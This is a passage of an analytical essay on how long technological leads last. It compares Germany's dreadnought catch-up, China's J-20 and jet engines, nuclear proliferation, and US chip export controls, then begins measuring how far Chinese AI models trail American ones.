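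More parts mean more ways for parts to interfere with each other. A machine with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten times as many parts gives about a hundred times as many pairs, and 300,000 parts give 45 billion. Most of those pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do. For example, Mauro Gilli told Franz-Stefan Gady of The Diplomat that a flawless component can corrode because of the electrical potential between it and the part next to it. Software has the same problem. In *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (2018), the Gillis gave 5.9 defects per thousand lines of code as an example of a fairly small error rate. At that rate, the F-22's software would have about 10,000 defects and the F-35's about 33,000.

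These measures are rough because a count of parts doesn't reflect how well engineers have divided a machine into modules so that most parts can be designed separately. The leader also has to deal with the same interactions between parts, so complexity alone makes a weapon slower to invent as well as to copy. The Gillis therefore need two further steps to show that complexity hurts the copier in particular.

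Some weapons have become harder to copy partly because they require more of what economists call absorptive capacity, the laboratories, test ranges, skilled workers and experience that a country needs before it can use what it has copied. Before the First World War, a great power could get most of this from its civilian industry, because the machine tools that made sewing machines, bicycles and cars could also make weapons. Rolls-Royce, a car maker, delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting work on one. Modern weapons need skills and tools that no civilian firm has. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil an aircraft's stealth. A spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, helped the Soviet Union learn how the Americans made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

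The Gillis also argue that know-how has become tacit, because engineers now learn what works through years of testing and cannot write all of it down. By contrast, Ford, which pioneered the moving assembly line, let journalists publish everything about it, and other manufacturers could learn the method from print. The Gillis quote Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". A country can also lose its own tacit knowledge. In the 1990s and again in 2005, the United States failed to remake Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and nearly everyone who had made it had retired or left. It succeeded after ten years and more than $90 million.

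The knowledge needed to build these weapons is also spread over many people. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, perhaps the best aircraft designer of his time, thought the F-117 would never fly. It flew because of flight-control software that dozens of people had spent more than twenty years developing. Klaus Fuchs could tell the Soviets a great deal about the atomic bomb because one physicist could understand the principle of implosion, whereas a defector from the F-35 programme would know only a very small part of the aircraft.

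All this makes it plausible that copying saves less than it used to. The counts of parts and code cannot show whether the drop is large enough to outweigh cheaper communication and large-scale hacking, so the Gillis rely on two cases to answer that question.

### Germany's answer to the Dreadnought

HMS *Dreadnought* had the firepower of two or three older battleships, and her steam turbines made her faster than any of them. Germany was poorly placed to respond. It had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876 and had little more than a decade of experience in building modern battleships. Admiral Tirpitz, who headed the Imperial Naval Office, made the problem worse by resisting costlier ships, which he feared would break up the coalition in parliament that paid for his fleet. German designers had known of the idea of an all-big-gun battleship since 1903 but kept drawing older types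 until late 1905. Tirpitz's policy also held back research on turbines. Until 1910 the navy designed its fire control (the instruments for aiming at a moving ship) for ranges of about 6,000 yards, but the Battle of Jutland in 1916 opened at well over twice that range.

Germany still caught up, within three to five years by the Gillis' estimate. By 1910–11 even German firms without a foreign partner were making good turbines. The German navy bought the best British rangefinder to test against its own new one and found that the two performed about equally. At Jutland in 1916, the only full meeting of the two fleets, 2.45 percent of British heavy shells hit and 2.3 percent of German ones. These rates are weak evidence that the equipment was equal, since hits also depended on light, smoke and training, but they give little support to the idea that Germany was still a generation behind.

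The Gillis present Germany's effort to match British battleships as a hard case in which imitation still succeeded, but in one respect it was easier than they suggest. They note that six inches of Krupp armour stopped about as much as eight inches of the older Harvey type, which they credit to Britain. But British steelmakers were using Krupp's process under licence. So although Germany was new to battleships, it was ahead in steel for warships before the race began, and its excellent chemical industry supplied better propellant for its guns.

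### China's pursuit of the F-22

The United States put the F-22 into service in 2005. Its shape and coatings make it hard to detect on radar, its engines let it cruise faster than sound without burning extra fuel in an afterburner, and its computers combine data from many sensors into one picture. Together, these features should let its pilot see an enemy and fire first.

China had far more help than Germany did. In 1962 a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, published the theory of how edges and surfaces reflect radar waves, and Lockheed's engineers used his work to design the F-117. From the 1980s, American professors published technical accounts of stealth. Chinese and Russian specialists examined the wreck of the F-117 that Serbia shot down in 1999. In 2007, 2009 and 2011 Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters.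 China also recruited former employees of Western aerospace firms, got help with avionics from Israel and built Russian Su-27 fighters under licence.

The result was the J-20, which China commissioned in 2017. Chinese sources admitted that the air force had rushed it into service in response to tension in the South China Sea. The Gillis list its faults as of early 2019:

- Its sides and rear reflected more radar than the F-22's, and so did the small forward wings, or canards.
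- It flew with Russian engines and later with an older Chinese type, neither of which could push it to supersonic cruise. The engine its designers wanted had exploded in a ground test in 2015.
- Chinese media reported problems with its flight-control software, which is easier to write than the software that fuses sensor data.

China's less advanced fighters also had problems. At one point the Chinese engines in the J-11, a copy of the Su-27, needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the original. The J-15 naval fighter could take off from a carrier only with half its fuel or with four missiles.

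Copying also seems to have saved China little money. The Gillis cite estimates that a J-20 costs $100 million to $120 million and an F-22 costs $143 million. They put the saving at 14 to 20 percent, though their own figures give 16 to 30 percent. The comparison is rough in any case, because part of any saving must come from lower Chinese wages.

The F-22 became operational about twenty years after the project began. China's J-20 also took about twenty years, from the late 1990s to 2017. China started some seven years before the F-22 entered service and finished twelve years after it. The Gillis conclude that imitation no longer saves time. But when China began, its aircraft industry had built only Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s, and it matched the pace of the world's most experienced aircraft makers. Without the stolen and borrowed knowledge, it would probably have needed much longer.

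The two cases also need to be judged by the same test. The Gillis count Germany as having caught up but not China, partly because the J-20 lacked its intended engine. But the first German dreadnought, *Nassau*, entered service in 1909 without turbines, and the first German battleship to have them, *Kaiser*, followed in August 1912. If entering service is enough to count as an equivalent, Germany took just under three years and China twelve. If the ship or aircraft must also have the right engines, Germany took almost six years and China about twenty. China took roughly four times as long by either rule.

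Both figures understate the lead in stealth itself. The F-117 became operational in 1983, 34 years before the J-20. That lead is longer than Prussia's in the needle gun, and longer than any industrial power held over its rivals in the famous cases since 1860. Brow ends the lead in 2002, but only because he counts air defences as an answer to stealth.

### Jet engines

Fighter engines show the effect of complexity more clearly than stealth does, because states have been trying to copy them since the 1940s. Soviet engineers needed only a few years to copy the Rolls-Royce engines that Britain sold them in 1946. China bought the rights to a more modern British engine, the Rolls-Royce Spey, in 1975, but did not produce it entirely from Chinese parts until the early 2000s, even though it had the engine itself and help from its makers.

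Jet engines have become harder to copy. The turbine blades of a modern fighter engine sit in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. They survive because the manufacturer grows each blade as a single crystal of nickel alloy and pierces it with fine holes that carry cooling air. An impurity in the casting or a small error in the width of a hole can destroy the engine. In a turbofan, a difference of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can matter. A copier cannot work out from a finished blade the temperatures and timings used to make it, and has to find them by trial.

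According to Andrea and Mauro Gilli, China spent some $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 on an engine for its combat aircraft. Only a handful of companies can make such engines, and China's success in civilian industry has not changed this much. Its C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from a joint venture of the American firm GE and the French firm Safran.

The Soviet Union took a few years to copy its engine, and China took a quarter of a century. Part of that gap is due to the copier rather than the engine. The Soviet Union was poor after the war, but it had a large aircraft industry and excellent metallurgists, and China in 1975 had neither. Money and talent do not explain the whole gap, however.

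### The exchange with critics

Horowitz and Pasandideh (2019), in *Correspondence*, challenged the article in the same journal a few months later, and the Gillis replied there. In Horowitz's own theory, the main obstacles to exploiting an innovation are the money and organisational change it requires, and hardware is the easier part. Drones are the obvious counterexample to the argument that complex weapons are hard to copy, since Russia and Ukraine have copied each other's within months. Mauro Gilli told Gady in 2019 that the earlier excitement about drone wars now looked "surreal". The war in Ukraine has made that remark look dated, but the long American lead with the Predator fits his view that reliable armed drones are hard to build and use.

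The objection the Gillis heard most often from political scientists was that a state with enough political will can catch up. They replied that the cases behind this belief, Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union under Stalin, date from the first half of the twentieth century, when a state could catch up by raising money and building large factories. By the 1970s the Soviet Union was falling behind even though it was still committing large resources. The Gillis argue that a government can't buy the years of experience it needs to imitate advanced weapons, though they don't claim that imitation has become impossible.

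Farley objected that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that coming second may be worth very little in this field. A stealth aircraft competes with enemy radar, so a few loose fasteners can cancel its advantage. The last step toward perfection is also the most expensive, and they cite an estimate that the final 10 percent takes 40 percent of the cost of most projects.

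That answer is a good one if the question is which aircraft wins a duel, but it raises the standard from building an equivalent to building one without flaws. It also assumes that China wanted an F-22. The Gillis think it did, because the J-20 has no gun for close combat and its engines were too weak for it, which suggests to them that it was meant to compete with the Americans at long range. But the J-20 could equally have been designed to attack the tankers and radar aircraft on which American fighters depend in the Pacific. A large fighter with long range and long-range missiles is well suited to that job, and would not need to beat an F-22 one against one to do it.

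Rivals can also offset a system instead of copying it. Gady noted that an anti-ship missile costs between a few hundred thousand dollars and a little over a million, while the newest American carrier costs $13 billion. Mauro Gilli replied that the United States does the same to its rivals, since its bombers force them to buy expensive air defences, and that China would hardly be building carriers and fighters if it thought missiles were enough. Both of Gilli's points are fair, but the United States still loses its lead if Chinese missiles keep its carriers away.

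### Complexity or distance

China had access to foreign designs and money but was still slow to imitate, so those two things are not enough to make imitation quick. Comparing China with Germany is much weaker evidence of why China was slow, because Germany in 1906 and China in the late 1990s differed not only in the complexity of the weapon but also in wealth, period, industry and how far behind they started.

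The Gillis chose China as a case that should favour their opponents, because its economy grew by 3,092 percent between 1991 and 2017, against 88 percent for Germany between 1890 and 1916, and because its military spending rose about tenfold while Germany's doubled. But growth that fast mostly reflects a very low starting point. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that income per person in Germany in 1913 was about three-quarters of Britain's, while in China in 2000 it was about an eighth of America's. China's military budget in 2017 was $228 billion, still well under half of America's. Its fighter industry also had little experience of original design. *China's Fighter Aircraft Development*, published by the Indian defence institute IDSA, describes how it built a series of jets by imitating Soviet models.

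In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-First Century*, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that China is much further behind the leader in technology than earlier rising powers were. They treat this gap as a separate obstacle from complexity, which they say has made it far harder to turn wealth into military strength. Evidence from other countries helps somewhat to separate the two effects.

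In the 1980s Japan led the world in much of high technology. It had worked with American arms makers for decades, and it based its F-2 fighter on the American F-16. Yet the political scientist Stephen Brooks, whom the Gillis quote, judged the F-2 no better than the F-16C and at least twice as expensive to produce. The F-2 was, though, among the first fighters with a modern electronically scanned radar. So a rich country could lead in one component and still get poor value from the whole aircraft, as the Gillis would expect.

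Russia's record fits neither explanation neatly. It inherited one of the world's two most experienced fighter industries, which made the engines China was buying, but it received its first production Su-57 stealth fighter in 2020, three years after China commissioned the J-20. Russia had the tacit knowledge but lacked money and electronics, so experience alone is apparently not enough either.

In 2017, six years after the last F-22 was built, a US Air Force study estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion, a quarter of the total cost of buying 194 aircraft. The Gillis take this as a measure of how hard it is for a country to copy even its own weapon. Some of the money would replace tools and electronic parts that nobody makes any more, so the figure also reflects how quickly a supply chain disappears.

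If complexity causes most of the delay, China's lag should persist or grow as it attempts harder aircraft, but if distance does, the lag should shrink as China gets richer and gains experience. In 2019 the Gillis thought China would not erode American superiority "any time soon", while CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, warned that China might match American technology, which the Soviet Union never did.

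### Chinese aircraft since 2019

China has moved faster than the Gillis' article would suggest. The best account is *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, which Justin Bronk wrote for the British defence institute RUSI in late 2025. In 2020 China had about 50 J-20s and was building about 20 a year. The aircraft was still technologically immature, which supports the Gillis' low opinion of it at the time. By late 2025 China had about 300 J-20s in service and was building about 120 a year of an improved version that Bronk calls mature. The United States has fewer than 190 F-22s, though it also has several hundred F-35s.

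The J-20 also got the engine its designers had wanted, the WS-15. It appears to have first flown with two of them on 28 June 2023, according to Kadidal (2023) of Janes. Army Recognition's *China's J-20 stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* reported a picture of a WS-15 on an aircraft still in factory primer, a sign of series production. 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* dates the engine's entry into service to 2026. EurAsian Times reported that Chinese state television gives its thrust as 18.5 tonnes (about 40,800 pounds), compared with around 35,000 pounds for each of the F-22's engines. The War Zone's *Our Best Look Yet At China's J-20A Fighter With WS-15 Engines* more cautiously credits it with at least 4,000 pounds more thrust than its predecessor, the WS-10, and notes that its exhaust nozzle does not swivel, unlike the F-22's.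 Earlier Chinese engines failed on durability, and nobody outside China yet knows how long a WS-15 runs between overhauls.

The table sets out when each country reached comparable points.

| Milestone | United States | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight of a prototype for a stealth fighter of the F-22's generation | August 1990 | January 2011 | 20 years |
| Large stealth fighter in service | F-22, 2005 | J-20, 2017 | 12 years |
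| The same, with its intended engine | F-22, 2005 | J-20A, 2026 | About 20 years |
| Smaller stealth fighter in service | F-35, 2015 | J-35, about 2025 | About 10 years |
| First known flight of a next-generation demonstrator | By 2020 | J-36, by December 2024 | About 4 years |

The gaps have shrunk, although the F-35 carries more than three times as much code as the F-22 and the next generation will presumably carry more still. This favours distance as the explanation. Some entries are less certain than others. RUSI judged in late 2025 that the J-35 was almost certainly still in low-rate production, while The Runway, an Australian air force site, calls it China's second operational stealth fighter. Demonstrators are also cheap compared with finished aircraft. The Gillis' strongest remaining defence is their 2018 point that photographs reveal very little about sensors and software. Most of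 the complexity now lies in those systems, and no public evidence shows whether a J-35 can fuse data as well as an F-35.

China's PL-15 air-to-air missile, in service since about 2015, and its larger PL-17 out-range their American and European equivalents, according to RUSI. In May 2025 Pakistani J-10 fighters used the PL-15's export version to shoot down at least one Indian Rafale, at a distance Pakistani officials gave as 200 kilometres. Ten years after the PL-15 appeared, the United States was still relying on the shorter-ranged AIM-120 and working to introduce its successor, the AIM-260. The United States has the world's most experienced arms industry, yet it has been about as slow to match a Chinese missile as China was to match an American fighter. This suggests that backwardness alone does not explain long lags, although the Americans may have felt little urgency for the first few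 years.

Even so, Bronk concludes that the traditional Western edge in the air is no longer guaranteed in the Pacific. After the Beijing parade of September 2025, *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam* went further and claimed that China had reached at least technical parity. It appeared in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian think tank. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from a parade, but China has also flown at least two designs for the generation after the J-20, the very large J-36 and the smaller J-50. Shephard Media reported a third tailless aircraft in August 2025. The American counterpart, the F-47, is due to first fly in 2028. RUSI expects China to get its new aircraft into production and service faster than Western countries do theirs.

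## Leads lengthened by withholding technology

American secrecy did not stop China from building stealth fighters, but secrecy is the mildest way to hold a rival back. Governments have also inspected foreign factories, refused to sell machines and pressed other countries to refuse too. They have gone furthest with nuclear weapons and advanced computer chips, so these are good cases in which to look for leads that lasted longer because the leader worked to keep them.

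### Nuclear programmes before and after 1970

The political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, compared nuclear weapons projects by the date they began. All seven that began before 1970 (the American, Soviet, British, French, Chinese, Israeli and Indian ones) produced a bomb, after about seven years on average. Ten more countries had started projects by 2012. Three of them (South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea) produced a bomb, after about 17 years on average. Six failed, and Iran's project was still undecided.

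Nuclear knowledge and equipment had spread widely in the meantime, so the later projects should have been faster if a lack of these had been the main obstacle. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the starting date made no difference, all six failures would fall in the later group only about one time in a hundred. Hymans reported in a later essay, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, that the pattern persists when the projects are coded in other ways.

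The average durations are less reliable than the success rates, because the later average covers only three countries. Pakistan began in 1972 and first tested in 1998, but it could probably have assembled a bomb about a decade earlier, and using the earlier date lowers the average by more than three years. But the averages also leave out projects that ran for decades without producing a bomb. Iran began in the mid-1980s and took 25 years to start accumulating uranium enriched to 20 percent, well short of weapons grade. Most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s predicted it would have a bomb by 2000, and later ones moved the date to 2005, 2010 and 2015. It still had none in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites.

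### Why the later projects took longer

Hymans blames bad management. Most of the later projects took place in developing countries with weak civil services, where politicians meddled in technical decisions and rulers bullied their scientists. In 1987 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, asked the head of Iraq's centrifuge team how long the first uranium-enriching machine would take. The man thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid of displeasing Kamel, who gave him 45 days. The rotor cracked on its first test run. Iraq spent $1 billion over ten years without producing any weapons-grade uranium. Libya bought everything that A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who ran a black market in nuclear technology, had to sell, and in 2003 inspectors found much of it still in its packing crates. Poverty does not explain these failures, since China built its bomb soon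 after a famine, while Iraq and Libya failed despite their oil wealth.

North Korea doesn't fit this account well. Its government is as coercive as any, and its first test in 2006 mostly fizzled, but by 2017 it had exploded a bomb several times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. So bad management may delay a determined state without stopping it. Hymans also concedes that the quality of state institutions is hard to measure precisely, and it is easier to find mismanagement in a project when you already know it failed.

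Knox and Squassoni (2021) write that most observers give the main credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. It had 57 members at the end of 1970 and now has 191, and only nine countries have the bomb. Hymans argues that the treaty became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, at least twenty years after the slowdown began, when suppliers lengthened their lists of controlled exports and inspectors became more thorough. But controls started closer to the slowdown than Hymans allows, because suppliers were already refusing some sales in the 1970s. After India's test in 1974 they set up what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and under American pressure France dropped planned sales to South Korea and Pakistan of plants for extracting plutonium from spent fuel.

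The third explanation is lower demand. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but most of the countries he had in mind never seriously tried to build them. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection instead. South Africa built half a dozen weapons and then dismantled them. Hymans thinks weak commitment usually results from poor progress, because leaders lose interest in projects that go badly, and he points out that France's project did well with lukewarm political support. He has a fair point about some projects, but poor progress doesn't explain why South Korea gave up a secret programme in the 1970s. It did so under American pressure, and its managers were plainly capable of large engineering projects, since the country later exported nuclear reactors.

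Demand and management probably worked together. Countries kept starting projects at about the same rate, seven in the three decades before 1970 and ten in the four decades after, but those best able to finish one had either done so already or decided not to try. The countries still trying were therefore weaker candidates, and some of the decisions not to try depended on the treaty and on American alliances. These influences cannot be separated using Hymans's figures, because the treaty, the alliances and the change in who was trying all fall on the same side of 1970.

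Withholding technology has kept nuclear weapons from most of the world, but it has delayed great powers determined to build them by several years at most. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. An American law ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, although British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb, and Britain tested its own in 1952. The Soviet Union told China in 1959 that it would not hand over a promised sample bomb, and China tested its own in 1964.

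### How an extreme-ultraviolet machine prints a chip

The chip controls are a harder test because their target is a great power. To make a chip, a factory projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, etches the pattern into the surface, and repeats this for dozens of layers. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns, which let the factory fit more transistors on the chip. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, and the best of them, immersion machines, print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer.

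Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. A laser hits tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second and turns them into plasma, which gives off the light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it travels through a vacuum and reaches the wafer by bouncing off extremely smooth mirrors. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines. According to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*, each weighs about 180 tons and sells for some $250 million. ASML worked on the technology for almost twenty years before chipmakers began using it commercially in 2019.

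A factory without EUV can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with DUV light. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, says that a single exposure can reach the 28-nanometre class at best, and that repeated exposures can take an immersion machine to 7 nanometres. (These sizes are names for generations of chips more than measurements.) Each extra exposure takes time and spoils more chips.

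The United States began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV exports in 2018, TechSpot reported, and in 2019 the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship a machine to China lapse. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China.

### Export controls since 2022

The wider controls on chips date from October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has changed them nearly every year since:

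- In October 2022 BIS required licences for sending China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.
- In October 2023 it tightened the limits to catch chips that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had slowed down to stay within the first rule.
- In December 2024 BIS added more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip's processor.
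- In January 2026 it loosened the rules. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips.
- In November 2026 it turned to chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Under the new rule, set out in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered firms more than a set amount of computing, equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

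BIS has also abandoned one large tightening of the controls, the AI Diffusion Rule. It issued this worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025, announced in May that it would not enforce it, and formally removed most of it in November 2026. Any estimate of the controls' effect therefore covers a policy that changed direction several times within four years.

### Chinese substitutes by late 2026

China had an EUV prototype by early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen by reverse-engineering the company's machines, according to a Reuters investigation published in Daily Sabah as *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025). They worked under false names and used parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). The official target is working chips by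 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 realistic, according to TechSpot. The prototype had made no chips by August 2026, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light source that it said was 90 percent Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put it three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines run at 250 watts or more. At 15 watts, each exposure would take about 17 times as long, so a factory could print chips with it but would struggle to do so profitably.

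Progress on DUV has been quicker than forecasters expected. In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion machines, and that three Chinese chipmakers would get the first ones that year. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make immersion machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. The Chinese target of five machines a year, against ASML's 130, is not yet a commercial scale, although ChinaTechNews presents the news as an embarrassment for the forecasters.

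China has made 7-nanometre chips for several years. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, by the American think tank CSIS, attributes them to DUV machines that Chinese firms bought from ASML and stockpiled before the restrictions. It also warns that Chinese announcements of breakthroughs have often proved false.

The research group Epoch AI has published the most detailed comparison of finished AI chips. The strongest 2026 chip from Huawei, China's leading designer, runs at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Measured in H100-equivalents, the rated computing power of one H100, that is 880,000 against 23 million, or less than 4 percent. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The main shortage now is high-bandwidth memory.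 If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory of this kind, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

### The gap in computing capacity

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI studied one place where such chips end up, a site in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest for AI. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and estimated how much heat the units could remove, which gave a power capacity of 286 megawatts for four buildings, three of which seemed to be running. Using Huawei's sales figures, they estimated that those three probably contained about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

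The 90 percent interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even its upper end is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. One pair of sites cannot represent two countries, though. Cottier and Bye think that two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, and a much bigger one may be on the way. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) covered a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt centre filled only with Chinese chips and had switched part of it on. With chips like Horinger's, a full gigawatt would still equal about a third of Colossus 2.

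### How much gets through

Restricted chips reach China despite the controls, in quantities that are large compared with China's own production. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so these chips are equivalent to roughly a million H100s or more, at least as much as Huawei's entire production for 2026.

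Part of their evidence comes from public trade data, in which China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping there. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them, so Taiwanese servers that pass through Malaysia appear only in China's figures. Ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China, account for some of the difference. But the servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and only AI servers cost that much.

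Huawei's own chips also contain leaked technology. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C, the chip that fills Horinger, that found processors made by Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea. The controls on machines have a different gap. The ban on advanced DUV equipment applied only to particular Chinese firms, so others could keep buying it, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP.

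Export controls can still limit China's AI computing even when they leak. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Opening the market would have a larger effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

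### Whether controls create the rival they are meant to stop

Techzine's *How close is China's EUV project to eliminating ASML's monopoly?* describes a warning from Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, that export controls would force China to develop the most advanced chipmaking technology on its own. The history of DUV partly supports him. Chinese chipmakers could buy ASML's immersion machines for most of two decades, and no Chinese company sold a competing one. The Netherlands began restricting the best models in 2023, and Chinese machines went into production three years later. But Chinese engineers had been working on such machines for years, and Beijing was spending heavily on self-reliance well before 2022, so the controls probably sped up an existing effort.

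Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) models how far ahead the United States would be in 2030 under different policies. The table gives American computing capacity as a multiple of what Chinese firms could use, including capacity they rent.

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser: Chinese firms rent through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
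| Strict: enforcement against smuggling and renting, no H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls widen the gap in either column. The argument against them is that policy also influences which column comes true. If strict controls made Chinese production grow quickly when it would otherwise have grown slowly, the right comparison is between the top left and bottom right cells, which are both 5 times. Controls would then have gained the United States only a larger gap before 2030, which Rhodium puts at 12 times in 2027. That assumption is extreme, because memory supply and the lack of EUV limit Chinese production however much Beijing wants it to grow, and a government that already sees dependence as a danger may not try much harder when the danger increases.

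### When a leader gains by withholding

Economists have modelled the decision to withhold. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, describe a technology leader and a laggard that both divide their resources between consumption ("butter") and arms ("guns"). With probability σ there is peace, and each country consumes what it made. Otherwise they fight over the combined output and each gets a share equal to its share of the guns. Country i's expected payoff is

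σ · Xi + (1 − σ) · [Gi / (G1 + G2)] · (X1 + X2)

where Xi is its butter, Gi its guns, and the two add up to its effective resources. Better technology raises those resources, and it is equally useful for butter and guns.

In one example, the leader has 10 units, the laggard has 1, and peace and war are equally likely. The laggard puts everything into guns, and the leader's payoff is 6.81. If a technology transfer raises the laggard to 4 units, the leader's payoff falls to 6.75, because both countries arm more and the laggard adds little to total output. If the transfer raises the laggard to 10, the leader's payoff rises to 7.5. So the leader refuses when the laggard could absorb only part of the technology, and agrees when it could absorb all of it. Camacho and colleagues find more generally that leaders are more likely to block transfers when the gap is large, conflict is likely and the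 laggard's ability to absorb technology is poor. They call the result a low-technology trap, since starting far behind keeps a country behind.

They tested this with patents filed across borders from 1995 to 2018, using sanctions as a sign of conflict. Patent flows from leaders to laggards were smaller than other flows where there was conflict, where the technological distance was greater and where the laggard could absorb less. The test is indirect, because a company may stop filing patents in a sanctioned country simply because it no longer sells anything there. If the model is right, withholding technology adds more to the longest leads than to leads over near-equals.

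### Resistance and the general trend

These cases undercut the idea that technology spreads ever faster whatever governments do, though they are consistent with it spreading faster when nobody tries to stop it. Withholding technology may also have become more effective. Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and banned the export of much textile machinery until 1843, but mechanics carried the designs abroad in their heads, and cotton mills soon appeared in Belgium, France and the United States. An EUV machine can't be reproduced from memory, for the same reasons that a stealth fighter is hard to copy.

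Withholding a technology also works only if buyers can't get it from another supplier. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government agreed to cooperate with the United States in keeping them from China. But when the United States refused to sell armed drones to several countries, China sold them its own, and the main effect of the refusal was that American firms lost the sales.

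Even for EUV, most of the lead in making the machines has little to do with export controls. Japan's Nikon and Canon, which once led the market for lithography machines, faced no export ban but gave up on EUV. Withholding did play some part, because in the late 1990s the US government let ASML join the programme that held its national laboratories' EUV research but kept both Japanese firms out. If China gets working chips from its own machine between 2028 and 2030, it will be nine to eleven years behind ASML's 2019 start, about half the time ASML took to develop the technology. The Dutch ban stopped China from buying the machines in 2019, when Taiwan and South Korea could, so China had to learn to make its own.

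## How far behind the leader AI developers are

China is years behind in chipmaking and has a small fraction of America's computing capacity, but its best AI models trail the best American ones by months. Researchers measure the gap with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score models. The leading companies are American, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their best models are closed, meaning that the companies keep them on their own computers and sell access. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have mostly published open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Since mid-2024, the lag of Chinese models behind American ones has therefore been almost the same thing as the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones.

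### How to calculate a lag

A follower's lag is the time between the leader reaching a given score and the follower reaching it. Epoch AI measures this with its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the first Chinese model to score higher came out in May 2024, a lag of 14 months.

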